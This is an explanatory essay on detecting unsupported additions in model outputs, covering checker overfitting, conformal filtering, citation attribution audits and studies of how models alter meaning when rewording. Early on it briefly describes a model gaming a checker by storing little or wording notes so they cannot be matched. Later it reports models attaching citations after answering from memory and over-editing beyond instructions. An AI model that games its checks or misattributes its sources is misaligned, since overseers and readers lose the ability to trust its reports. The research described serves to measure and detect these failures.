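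Training a model against a checker applies the same pressure over many more attempts. Researchers have trained summarisers using question-answering and entailment scores as rewards, and Katwe and colleagues suggest using CHI this way too. A model trained on CHI would learn to include the extra facts that human summarisers tend to add, because the measure rewards them.

A model can also improve its score by writing less. Kwon warns that a memory system can lower its flag rate by rarely storing anything, or by wording its notes so that the checker cannot match them to a source. FACTWASH therefore reports how often each of these happens alongside the flag rate. The FACTS judges similarly check that a response answers the request before checking whether the source supports it.

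Developers can overfit the checker too. Kwon added 40 terms to a word list used to catch unusual hedges and attributions. The share caught rose from 25% to 92% on the examples that had inspired the new terms, but was 14% on new examples written to be similar. Developers can guard against both kinds of overfitting by keeping a separate checker and fresh human labels for the final test, and never using either to choose outputs.

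### Withholding doubtful claims

A tool can also give a statistical guarantee by leaving out every claim the checker is not confident about. The standard technique, *conformal prediction*, sets the confidence cut-off using examples that people have already labelled.

The developer first collects n sources with their outputs, and people mark the additions. The checker gives every claim a confidence score. For each output i, let t_i be the highest score of any addition in it, or 0 if it has none. A cut-off of t_i, with only higher-scoring claims kept, would remove every addition from that output. The developer sorts these values and sets the cut-off for new outputs at the k-th smallest, where

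k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and α is the acceptable rate of failure. The brackets mean rounding up. With 99 labelled outputs and α = 0.1, k is 90, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest value. If a new output comes from the same mix of cases as the labelled ones, the chance that it has no additions left after filtering is at least 90%.

The guarantee holds even with a poor checker, but the tool then has to withhold more. Because the rule permits omissions, a tool that output nothing would still satisfy the guarantee. GauntletScore doesn't use this method, but its results suggest how much a tool might have to withhold. Two of its models confidently agreed that the source supported a claim in only 20% of cases, and 98.7% of those verdicts were correct. A tool that kept only those claims would make few mistakes, but it would discard four-fifths of its material.

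The 90% is also an average, so the tool might succeed on nearly all short news articles, fail on most long contracts, and still meet its target. An "addition" here means whatever the people labelling the examples marked as one. If they accepted "A larger trial is needed" as a fair report of S4, the guarantee would allow it.

The guarantee also no longer holds if the cases change after the developer sets the cut-off, for example when users submit a new kind of document, the developer updates the model, or a program starts rewording rejected claims until they pass. The developer would then have to collect new outputs, have people label them, and set the cut-off again.

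## Linking each statement to its source

Conformal prediction limits how often additions reach readers on average, but it cannot show whether a particular sentence is sound. *Attribution* is meant to help readers judge individual sentences. The model may write in its own words, but it must link every statement to the passage that supports it. A reader can then check each statement against its linked passage, and reject it if the passage doesn't support it, without searching the whole source.

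### When a passage supports a statement

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a test that several later studies use. A statement s is *attributable to identified sources* if the system supplies passages P and a "generic hearer" would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to P, s".

The judge must first turn s into a sentence that makes sense alone. In one of their examples, a user asks a chatbot about George Harrison's first solo album and then asks how old he was when it came out. The chatbot replies, "he was 25 years old". The judge expands this to "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released" and compares the longer sentence with the passage. A passage that gives his date of birth (25 February 1943) and the album's release date (November 1968) supports the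 sentence, even though it never states his age at the time.

Simple arithmetic therefore passes the test, as in "Ten more people recovered on the drug than on the placebo" with links to S1 and S2. Other sums are harder to judge. Rashkin and colleagues imagine a passage with the running times of three films and a statement that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The running times add up to 558, but the judge also has to know that these three films make up the trilogy, and some judges may not. "A larger trial is needed" also passes as a report of S4, because "according to" supplies the missing attribution.

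### Citation precision and recall

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) uses the test to define two scores. *Citation recall* is the share of statements that their citations fully support. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that help to support their statements. Liu and colleagues want a citation for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because some readers may not find it obvious.

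A citation counts towards precision if it fully supports its statement. A citation that supports only part of a statement counts if all the statement's citations together support the whole of it and none does so alone. The formula is

precision = (full supporters + partial supporters that count) / all citations.

Here is a three-sentence summary of the drug-trial source, with its citations:

| Summary sentence | Cites | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
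|---|---|---|---|
| "Within a week, 60 of 100 people recovered on the drug and 50 of 100 on the placebo." | S1, S2 | Yes, by both together | S1, S2 |
| "Two people on the drug had a rash." | S3, S4 | Yes | S3 |
| "The drug speeds recovery." | S1 | No | None |

Recall is 2/3 (67%) and precision is 3/5 (60%). If the model cited all four source sentences after every summary sentence, recall would stay at 67% but precision would fall to 3/12 (25%). Deleting the last sentence of the original summary would raise recall to 100% and precision to 75%.

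Recall can be low even when the model added nothing. The sentence about the rash copies S3 word for word, but it would count as unsupported if it cited only S4. Someone has to search the rest of the source to tell a bad link from an addition.

### Writing first and finding support afterwards

A tool can add the links once the text is complete. *Attributed Text Generation via Post-hoc Research and Revision* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) describes RARR, an early system that does this. A language model reads a draft and writes questions about its claims, such as when the television series *Millie Inbetween* premiered. The program sends each question to Google Search and keeps the most relevant four-sentence extract. The model then judges whether the draft and the extract agree on the answer, and edits the draft if they do not. In the *Millie Inbetween* example, it changed the premiere date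 from 24 February to 1 October 2014.

Asking neutral questions helps the program find evidence against the draft. A search for the sentence "Georgia is called the Peach State, but California actually produces the most peaches" returned an article that supported it. The question "Which state produces the most peaches?" returned a newer article that named South Carolina.

Gao and colleagues tested RARR on 150 passages from each of three tasks. It raised the share of attributable sentences from 35.4% to 43.4% for factual answers, from 24.5% to 31.5% for chains of reasoning, and from 13.2% to 28.3% for dialogue. Judges found that its edits kept the original intent at least 90% of the time. Another editing system achieved higher attribution, between 48% and 52%, but kept the intent in at most 40% of cases, often because it reduced a whole passage to one sentence.

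RARR edits a claim only if the evidence contradicts it. Given the drug-trial source instead of the web, it should correct "70 recovered on the placebo", but it would leave "All the adults were over 65" alone because nothing in the source contradicts it. A tool that forbids additions would also have to delete claims it finds no evidence for.

*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compares adding citations during writing with adding them afterwards, mostly using a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. On a fact-checking dataset, citing during writing scored 94% for correctness but included only 27% of the relevant sources, while citing afterwards scored 75% and included 74%. Across all the datasets, human judges found that the evidence backed every claim in 78% of outputs when citations were added afterwards and 69% when they were added during writing. They also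 found citations that were fabricated or from outside the collection in 37% and 41% of outputs, respectively, so neither method was dependable with this model.

### Choosing passages before writing

The tool can instead choose its evidence before it writes. *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) splits the work into selecting passages, grouping them by planned sentence, and writing one sentence from each group. For the drug trial, a model might put "60 recovered within a week" and "Of 100 given a placebo, 50 did" in one group and the rash in another. Each group then becomes the citation for its sentence, so nobody has to look for support later.

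The researchers had Google's Gemini model summarise several documents and answer questions from them, and compared the results with a method that cites whole documents. The average length of the cited text per sentence fell from 844 tokens to 75 for summaries and from 2,153 to 48 for answers. Human judges found that the shorter citations fully supported 94.4% of the sentences in answers, compared with 87.6% for whole documents. In summaries, the shorter citations fully supported 79.9% of the sentences, compared with 89.3% for whole documents.

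Some decline is natural, because a whole document is more likely than a short extract to contain any given detail. Slobodkin and colleagues examined 109 sentences that lacked full support and found that about 42% had partial support. The missing details were often in the same source sentence as the selected passage or in an adjacent one. The model could use those details because it still had the whole document, with the selected passages marked. Hiding the rest of the document would prevent this, but the model would then have to write about "50 did" without the context that explains "did".

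### Reading the link from the model's attention

A program can also record links while the model writes. As a language model produces each token, it gives every earlier token a numerical weight, called *attention*, which controls how much that token contributes to the next step. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Abstention*, used these weights to link clinical summaries to their sources. Their system, ClinTrace, averages the weights across all parts of the model and adds them up for each source sentence. If a(i) is the average weight on source token i, the output token's strongest connection is

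c = max over source sentences S of Σ a(i), summing over the tokens i in S.

ClinTrace assigns the token to the source sentence that gives this maximum. If enough tokens in a summary sentence are assigned to the same source sentence, the program links the two sentences. It also combines the values of c into a "groundedness" score, on the theory that a model's attention is more scattered when it invents something.

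Yan and colleagues tested ClinTrace on 3,265 doctor–patient dialogues and radiology reports, using two models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. On the text-only cases, its links scored between 88 and 97 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missing and extra links. When the researchers asked the same models to name their own sources, they scored 29 to 42, not much better than the 27 to 31 for random links.

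Attention was much less useful for finding unsupported sentences. For the model with medical training, a randomly chosen faithful sentence had a higher groundedness score than a randomly chosen faulty one 77% of the time. For the general-purpose model the figure was 59%, and guessing would give 50%. A simple measure of similarity between sentences did about as well on the medical model (76%) and better on the general one (70%).

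Withholding the least-grounded fifth of the medical model's 3,000 sentences raised the share of fully supported sentences from 61.7% to 72.6%. By those figures, about 490 of the 600 withheld sentences lacked full support, which is a good rate for a flag, but so did about 660 of the remaining 2,400. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, labeled both the links and the support, and the researchers checked only 100 of the labels by hand.

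### Whether the model used the passage it cites

A passage can support a statement even if it had no influence on what the model wrote. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that has memorised the capital of Germany. It can answer "Berlin" from memory and then cite any document that mentions Berlin. The citation looks perfect if the document states that Berlin is the capital, but is wrong if the document is about Berlin's night-life. They call answering from memory and adding a citation afterwards *post-rationalization*, and it makes even correct citations a poor guide to how the model reached its answer.

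An obvious way to test for it is to remove the cited document and see whether the answer changes. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) expresses this as a score for a claim c and a document d:

score = Pr(c | d present) − Pr(c | d removed).

A score near zero suggests that the document made no difference, though it could also mean that another document contained the same fact. The paper argues that attention weights cannot detect post-rationalization, because they show only a correlation between the document and the output. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that ClinTrace's links have the same limit.

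Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model specialized for answering with citations. They took short phrases from its cited answers, pasted them into other documents, and asked the same questions again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases if the document was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else. *The Deterministic Horizon* repeats the 57% as an upper figure for current systems in general, but that result comes from one model and one kind of document.

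Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control without the planted words. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then pasted "Heath Ledger plays the" into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon, although the article about Ledger was still there.

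Planting four words in an uncited passage moved the citation for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. The control was most important for passages that the model had already cited elsewhere in its answer. The model had cited all of these before planting, and it cited between 79% and 90% of them somewhere in the new answer, so these high rates do not show that planting attracted citations. The control does not explain why the rates for uncited passages are so far below 57%, since in both studies the rate before planting was zero. The studies used different models and different rules for choosing the planted words and counting citations.

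These experiments show that models sometimes place citations by matching words. I don't think they show that the answers came from memory, because a model could take Ledger's name from the right article and then attach the wrong link. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) examined the citing process directly by swapping internal values between two runs of Llama-3.1-8B, one with a relevant document and one with an irrelevant one. The decision to cite depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in both the document and the question. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the most important factors, which suggests that citing and answering are partly separate processes. The evidence comes from one small model and simple factual questions.

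Rewarding a model for correct answers doesn't seem to make it cite the passages it uses. Khan and Bhuyan compared Qwen2.5-7B with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it in this way. Two agents followed the planted words about as often as the original model, and the third followed them slightly more often. The experiment could reliably detect only changes of about seven percentage points or more, so it may have missed a smaller improvement.

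A reader who only wants to rule out additions just needs a passage that supports the statement, whether or not the model used it. Whether the model used the passage matters more to a developer who wants to know when citations will fail. For example, a model that chooses citations by matching names could link "60 recovered on the placebo" to S2, which mentions the placebo but gives a different number.

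### Audits of citations

In early 2023, Liu and colleagues had 34 people judge answers from four AI search engines, each given 1,450 queries. On average, the citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence. Answers that seemed more useful tended to have less accurate citations. Liu and colleagues suspected that engines which copied closely from web pages got their citations right but included irrelevant material.

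More recent audits still find many faults, though they measure different things. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity on questions about the news. Journalists judged more than 3,000 answers, according to ASIS International's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust*.

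Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, describes an audit of the AI-written answers at the top of Google's search results. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, gave 14 models a web search tool and had them write research reports. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined the papers that three open models cited in answers about biomedical research.

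| Audit | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC | More than 3,000 news answers | 31% had a significant sourcing problem (72% for Gemini, under 25% for each of the others) |
| Webb | 4,876 claims in 1,609 Google answers | Citations supported 67% of claims |
| Onweller and colleagues | Reports on 130 queries | Citations supported 39% to 77% of linked claims, across 11 commercial models |
| *OpenBioRQ* | 4,649 citations of real papers | 37% supported the claim, 47% partly supported it, and 16% were the wrong paper |

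In Webb's sample, 91% of Google's answers were correct, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported. An answer can, for example, get the requested date right and then add details that its links do not confirm. Oumi, the company behind the audit, sells the kind of checker it used. It compared claims only with the extracts that Google had highlighted, so other parts of the same pages may have supported some of the claims it counted as unsupported.

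The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that 37% of correct answers lacked full support in October 2025 and 56% in February 2026, after Google moved to a newer model. Webb's account shows that these figures come from only 158 queries and are percentages of all answers, including incorrect ones, so the percentages of correct answers would be about 42% and 60%. Google objected that the test questions contained errors and did not resemble real searches.

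The Times article also describes an answer that gave the wrong year for the opening of the Bob Marley Museum. It had three links: one to a Facebook post that didn't mention the date, one to a vague travel blog, and one to a Wikipedia page that gave two different years. A program that only tests whether links work would have passed all three. In Onweller and colleagues' audit, links from the commercial models worked at least 94% of the time, but the pages often did not support the claims.

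When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of GPT-5.4's linked claims that were supported by their sources fell from 79% to 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%. Their method may overstate how many claims lack support, because it applies each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the passage, and a writer may have meant it for only the last one. The judgements about support also came from a language model, after the researchers had reviewed 50 to 100 of them.

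Results on other tests are sometimes much better, but they vary too widely for a single figure to describe how well assistants cite. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a test with 100 research tasks on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's research agent to 94% for Claude with search. On another set of 100 tasks, the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

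Dividing the work between several models can hide added information. In an example from *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), a note-taking model invented a procedure for Google's cloud software, including commands that do not exist in the official documentation, and cited the documentation anyway. Another model then wrote a cautious, general version of the claim for the final report. The notes fully supported that version, so a checker that compared the report with the notes would have approved it. Each statement therefore has to link to the original source, and somebody has to check the statement against that source.

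### What readers do with citations

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found that people trusted a chatbot's answers more when they included citations, even random ones. The study showed people answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and some random, and asked how much they trusted the answers.

Trust was lower among people who checked the citations. Bad citations may have put them off, or they may have checked because they already had doubts. Ding and colleagues had predicted this pattern on the theory that people monitor what they distrust. If the theory is right, adding citations could reduce the checking they are meant to make possible.

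Citing selected passages instead of whole documents makes checking quicker. In Slobodkin and colleagues' study, judges took an average of 22 seconds to check a summary text against selected passages and 47 seconds against whole documents. For answers to questions, the times were 35 and 59 seconds. The judges were paid to check, so these times don't measure how many ordinary readers would do it.

A tool that works from a single supplied document could print the supporting passage beside each sentence, so readers would not have to click to see it. In the drug-trial summary, "The drug speeds recovery" would appear next to "Of 100 adults given the drug, 60 recovered within a week", and a reader could see that the passage contains no comparison. Yan and colleagues suggest highlighting the sentences with the weakest support so that clinicians check those first. With their medical model, highlighting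 a fifth of the sentences would point clinicians to many real faults, but a clinician who checked only those would miss more than half of the faulty sentences.

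## The objection that every rewording changes the meaning

Printing a passage beside each sentence helps only if a reader can judge whether two different wordings mean the same thing. In *There are no lossless transformations of natural-language text*, Alpert (2026) argues that "every rewrite and rephrase changes the meaning of your writing". The post began as a policy on AI writing for engineers at Clay, where Alpert works. Alpert counts structure and wording as part of what a writer intends, because they determine which ideas get emphasis.

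Alpert also expects losses because a rewriter lacks the writer's detailed picture of what they mean. The draft contains only part of that picture, so a model can't determine which choices were deliberate. Someone who writes "60 of 100" may want readers to notice how small the trial was. A model that changes this to "60%" keeps the proportion but removes the reminder of the trial's size.

In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), a study of personal writing, people edited model-written drafts to match their own style and reported correcting facts in about 31% of the documents. One person changed "Zoom" to "WhatsApp video call". The rate would probably be lower for a model that only rewords a finished draft, since it has fewer gaps to fill.

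A LessWrong moderator made a related argument in a comment replying to an author who had written a draft by hand, including all the facts and the overall structure, and had a model turn it into flowing prose. The moderator argued that a model given such a draft adds a great many "facts" of its own, because qualifiers and logical connectors often convey more to a reader than the stated facts do.

Suppose someone's notes on the drug trial read "drug: 60 of 100; placebo: 50 of 100; rash: 2", and a model writes, "Although two people had a rash, 60 of 100 recovered on the drug, compared with only 50 on the placebo." The numbers are right, but the sentence adds two judgements that the notes don't support. "Although" suggests that the recoveries outweigh the rash, and "only" suggests that 50 is a disappointing result.

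Willison (2026), who had earlier recommended using models as calculators for words, called Alpert's post "really good". The two positions are compatible, because Willison singles out the part of Alpert's policy that requires writers to stand behind every sentence, even if a model helped with it.

### A strong claim and a weaker one

The objection combines two claims that need different evidence. The strong claim is that no two wordings mean the same thing. A sceptic could apply it even to "The authors say a larger trial is needed" and "A larger trial is needed, according to the authors". Both report the same opinion, but the second puts the need for a trial first, and "according to" may hint that the writer has doubts.

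If meaning includes emphasis and tone, the strong claim is hard to deny. But it is a weak argument against using models, because it applies equally to human copy editors and to authors who revise their own work. A rewording can also change the meaning without adding information. "More than half of the adults on the drug recovered within a week" omits the exact count in S1 but states nothing that S1 doesn't support. Alpert warns that "information will be lost", but a rule against additions permits such losses. The strong claim is a problem for the rule only where a change of wording gives readers a new belief, as "only" does in the example above.

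The weaker claim is that models change meaning in ways that authors would reject. Alpert's policy seems to rest on this claim. It lets engineers use AI for brainstorming, drafting and proofreading, and Alpert expects that they may reasonably rely on models more as the models get better at understanding what people think. Better models would not help if the problem lay in language itself.

*New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, which still allows light edits, makes the weaker claim that models add qualifiers and swap vocabulary, very often in "unendorsed ways". It suggests that authors miss these changes because people tend not to read typical model prose closely.

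Some authors disagreed in the comments. One, who dictated posts and had Claude clean up the transcripts, had not noticed it adding or omitting points against their intentions. They later reread the cleaned-up transcripts, found them basically useless, and began rewriting them by hand, though they mostly blamed the dictation for lacking detail. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that an author's first impression of an edited text may not be reliable.

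### What models change when they edit essays

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, ran two experiments on how models affect what people write. In the first, 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to GPT-4o mini, and the other 45 wrote without a model. Heavy users' essays were 69% more likely to stay neutral on the question than essays written without a model. Heavy users also found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them.

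This result is weak evidence about rewording, because heavy users had the model generate much of the text. They also chose to use it heavily, and people without a firm opinion may have been more likely to do so. In that case, some of their essays would have been neutral even without the model.

The second experiment bears more directly on the objection. It used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. Each student had received an expert's comments on a first draft and then revised it. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, with and without the expert's comments, and compared the models' revisions with the students' own.

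The researchers measured changes in meaning with *embeddings*. An embedding program turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar content tend to get similar lists. Researchers can therefore treat each text as a point and measure how far an edit moves it. The table shows how far the essays moved, as measured with the embedding program MiniLM, when GPT-5 mini edited them without the expert's comments.

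| Name of the condition | Instruction to the model | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Revise the essay for grammar | 0.051 |
| Minimal | Rewrite the essay at a similar word count | 0.240 |
| Expansion | Add more detail and depth | 0.361 |

The "minimal" result is less alarming than it looks because the prompt was to rewrite the essay at about the same length, not to make minimal edits, and the models followed that prompt. The result shows that a request to rewrite can change an essay nearly as much as a request to expand it, but not that models fail to follow an instruction to change little.

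The grammar prompt did ask for a limited edit, and it moved the essays much less. By a second embedding program, adding the expert's comments roughly tripled how far the grammar edits moved the essays, from 0.013 to 0.042 for GPT-5 mini and from 0.012 to 0.033 for Gemini. The comments covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so they conflicted with the request to fix the grammar. Saha and colleagues similarly found that models polishing peer reviews added more content if the prompt included the paper.

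The students' revisions moved the essays shorter distances than the models' did, and in more varied directions. They also kept more of the original vocabulary. On a scale where 0 means identical word frequencies and 1 means no words in common, most student revisions scored between 0.2 and 0.3, while the "minimal" rewrites averaged about 0.6. The models changed more even though they were asked only for a rewrite of similar length, while the students were free to change their arguments. The comparison is less useful for judging the grammar edits, because the students were doing a different task.

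One example supports the weaker claim better than any of these averages. A student concluded that, "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Claude 3.5 Haiku, asked for a grammar edit, changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It also removed "perhaps" and added that America would not be ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. The student would surely have rejected the edit. Abdulhai and colleagues write that such changes were frequent, but they base this on reading examples and give no rate.

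### What embedding distance can and cannot measure

An embedding combines a text's topic, style and claims in one list of numbers, so you can't tell from the distance between two texts which of these changed. Swapping "perks" and "cons" in a sentence keeps the same words but reverses the conclusion, and it may change the embedding very little. Replacing slang throughout an essay may change the embedding more without altering any claim.

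Similarity scores also vary with the embedding program. Wang and Spitz (2025), in *Quantifying the Risks of LLM- and Tool-assisted Rephrasing to Linguistic Diversity*, had four writing assistants and six language models rephrase 819 paragraphs, including news, speeches, manuals and academic writing. They scored how similar each rephrased paragraph was to its original, where 1 means identical embeddings.

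| Rephrased by | SBERT similarity | ALBERT similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Grammarly | 0.987 | 0.995 |
| Four writing assistants, average | 0.943 | 0.985 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.942 | 0.985 |
| Six language models, average | 0.906 | 0.979 |

The language models changed the paragraphs noticeably more than the writing assistants did when measured with the first program, but the second program detected hardly any change. Wang and Spitz conclude that language models should not simply replace writing assistants, although the two groups' scores overlapped a lot. GPT-4o mini scored about the same as the average assistant, and the least faithful assistant, Rephrase, scored below four of the six models.

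Paragraph length is a simpler measure and gives clearer evidence of loss. The language models shortened the paragraphs on average, although the prompts asked only for rephrasing, and one model, Aya-23, cut them by about a quarter. Wang and Spitz suspect that training on summarising tasks led the models to condense. This is a serious fault for someone who wants every point kept, but it matters much less to someone who only wants to prevent additions.

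### What an instruction to preserve voice protects

Researchers can avoid some of the problems with embeddings by counting particular features. Van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each revise 300 short personal stories, using three prompts for each story: improve it while preserving its meaning, rewrite it, and improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone. Van Nuenen then measured 13 features of style in all 2,700 results.

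With the first prompt, all three models shifted all 13 features in the same direction, towards more formal and varied prose. The plain request to rewrite had about the same effect, so the word "improve" was not responsible. Asking the models to keep the author's voice reduced the average shift by 32%, but it protected some features much better than others. The table shows the main examples and two features from a separate analysis of how narrators present their experiences.

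| Feature | Change with the "improve" prompt | Effect of asking for the author's voice |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion words | Up 14% | Shift reduced by about 55% |
| Average word length | Up 8.5% | Shift reduced by about 55% |
| Contractions ("can't") | Down 31% | Little change from the original on average |
| First-person pronouns | Down 9% | Shift reduced by only 10–15% |
| Share of function words ("the", "of") | Down 8% | Shift reduced by only 10–15% |
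| Hindsight phrases ("looking back") | Up | Still up |
| Causal words ("because") | Down | Still down |

Van Nuenen suggests that users have more control over what a model adds than over what it removes. That would help a rule against additions, which doesn't have to prevent removals. Hindsight phrases such as "I now realise" are an exception, and a model that inserts one credits the author with an insight the author may never have had.

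Instructing a model to preserve the author's voice can also backfire. One author described noticing that a stranger on a chat server had changed their name to "disgusting trash", and messaging them to ask if they were all right. Claude, given this instruction, added "Something inside me shifted" and described the kindness as "exactly what another person needed to hear". The author had written only that they had made someone's day better, so readers of the new version would be misled by feelings and effects that Claude had invented.

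Smaller changes can add claims too. The chief actuary of a health insurer said that the company's main business was selling insurance and that setting prices required projecting healthcare costs. Gemini rewrote this so that the insurance business became the actuary's own "primary focus" and the job required "accurately forecasting" costs. Few readers would notice either change in a polished paragraph.

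Van Nuenen nevertheless considers the content mostly unchanged, because the rewrites had average similarity scores of 0.84 to 0.90, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of stories. These scores come from MiniLM, which Abdulhai and colleagues also used to argue that models change meaning. A score of 0.85 can't show whether the meaning changed, because the actuary's story would be about insurance and the author's story about kindness to a stranger either way. Van Nuenen also didn't ask the authors which changes they would accept.

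### Hedges and limited edits

Changes in certainty are easier to judge, because a reader can see whether a claim has become stronger. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) found that paraphrases distorted how certain a text was even when they stayed close to its length and had high similarity scores. Repeated paraphrasing could gradually weaken words expressing uncertainty. In the drug-trial example, "The drug may cause a rash" might become "The drug can cause a rash" and then "The drug causes a rash". Medical texts may be especially vulnerable, since the medical sources in the study had 4.84 words expressing uncertainty per 100, compared with 1.54 in another collection.

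Grammar correction should leave hedges alone. However, *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (2026) cites evidence that language models asked for minimal corrections routinely also make optional changes for fluency. The researchers therefore used a specialised system for their minimal-correction condition.

*When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) examined 530 repairs in which leading models fixed a program but changed far more of it than necessary, often by replacing the way a function handled its data or adding extra safety checks. The paper attributes this to a misunderstanding of the task, since the models behaved as if asked to make the code more robust. Telling them to preserve the original code helped, which suggests a partial remedy. It may be less effective for prose, because tests can show whether a code repair works but no comparable test shows whether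 a reworded paragraph still makes the same argument.

### What readers gained from simplified texts, and what changed

The best evidence in favour of rewording comes from a randomised test of Google's simplification tool, reported in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025). The 4,563 participants were adults with no background in the subject they were assigned. They read difficult excerpts in original form, simplified form or both, and answered two multiple-choice questions about each excerpt. The 31 excerpts covered medicine, biology, law, finance, literature, philosophy, aerospace and computing.

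When people could look back at the text, those who read the original answered 44.3% of questions correctly, and those who read the simplified version answered 48.2% correctly. Guessing would give 20%. The gain was 3.9 percentage points, plus or minus about 2.3. The overall gain was similar when people could not look back at the text. For medical research papers, the gain was much larger, at 14.6 points.

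Readers also felt more confident and found the task easier. Guidroz and colleagues warn that confidence is a poor guide to comprehension, because it rose significantly even on subjects where accuracy improved only modestly. The participants were paid survey-takers with a reason to answer quickly, so people who badly want to understand a diagnosis or a lease might benefit more or less.

The tool's developers tried to limit changes in meaning. One model wrote the simplified versions, and another broke each original into separate claims and checked for losses, additions and distortions. A third model used the scores to improve the instructions over 824 rounds. The scoring deducted 4 points for a false addition, 1 for an off-topic one, and none for one that was true and relevant.

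The additions in the simplified texts are therefore not surprising. One original mentions emphysema, a lung disease, without explaining it. The simplified version adds that it "damages the air sacs in the lungs". Ardila and Kakarmath (2025), in *Making complex text understandable*, distinguish simplification from explanation, which they say often adds information. Yet they partly credit the improvement on this text to the definitions.

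A definition of this kind falls between knowledge of the language and a claim about the subject. A specialist would already know it, but a reader with only the original could not confirm it. A strict tool could put the definition in brackets or leave it out, though leaving it out would make the text somewhat harder to understand.

The same text contains a worse change. The original calls the condition "increasingly recognized", which means doctors identify it more often. The simplified version says it is "becoming more common", which means more people have it. The source does not support this, and a patient could easily find it alarming.

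Simplification helped most on this text. The share of people who correctly answered a question about what the disease does to the lungs rose by 38 percentage points. The researchers wrote the questions from the originals without seeing the simplified versions, which prevented them from favouring the tool. But it also meant that the questions tested whether readers could find certain facts, and were not designed to detect new claims. A reader could learn how the disease affects the lungs and still come away with a false belief about how common it is becoming.

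Another simplified text is less certain than its source. The original states that changes in metabolism "lead to" changes in the liver, while the simplified version says they "can lead to" them. Under the logical test, this is an omission, because the weaker claim follows from the stronger one. Rewording can therefore weaken a claim as well as exaggerate it, and a checker has to look for both if its user wants the meaning kept intact.

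Specialists in revision would not expect simplification to leave a text's meaning intact. *Making Revisions Understandable* (2026), a survey of research on edits, reports that one common classification counts grammar correction as a surface edit but puts simplification among the edits that change meaning, along with adding new information.

### Keeping the meaning for a stated purpose

A defender of rewording can accept that every change of wording alters something but reply that the difference often doesn't matter. A patient who needs to know whether a trial found side effects does not need the report's exact rhythm. On this view, two texts have the same meaning only relative to a purpose, and the purpose determines which questions a reader must be able to answer the same way from either text.

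One way to make this exact is to let Q be the set of questions that matter for the purpose, and a(t, q) the answer that text t gives to question q, which may be "not stated". A rewording r then keeps the meaning of source s for that purpose if

a(r, q) = a(s, q) for every q in Q.

A rewording keeps the meaning if it gives the same answers as the source to a chosen set of questions. If that set contains every possible question, including "Which verb did the writer use?", then no rewording keeps the meaning and the objection is correct, but few readers have a use for all of those answers. The rule against additions is less demanding than a rule that the meaning be kept, because it also allows the rewording to leave a question unanswered.

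The questions must include some that the source does not answer, or an addition can go unnoticed. In Google's study, asking whether the lung disease was becoming more common would have exposed the false claim, because the correct answer was "not stated".

Two rewordings of S4 ("The authors say a larger trial is needed") show how far the reply works. Both correctly keep the attribution.

| Question | S4 | "The authors call for a larger trial" | "The authors admit that a larger trial is needed" |
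|---|---|---|---|
| Whose view is this? | The authors' | The authors' | The authors' |
| What do they think is needed? | A larger trial | A larger trial | A larger trial |
| Are they right? | Not stated | Not stated | Yes, by implication |
| Were they reluctant to say so? | Not stated | Not stated | Yes, by implication |
| Are they urging someone to run the trial? | Not stated | Yes | Not stated |

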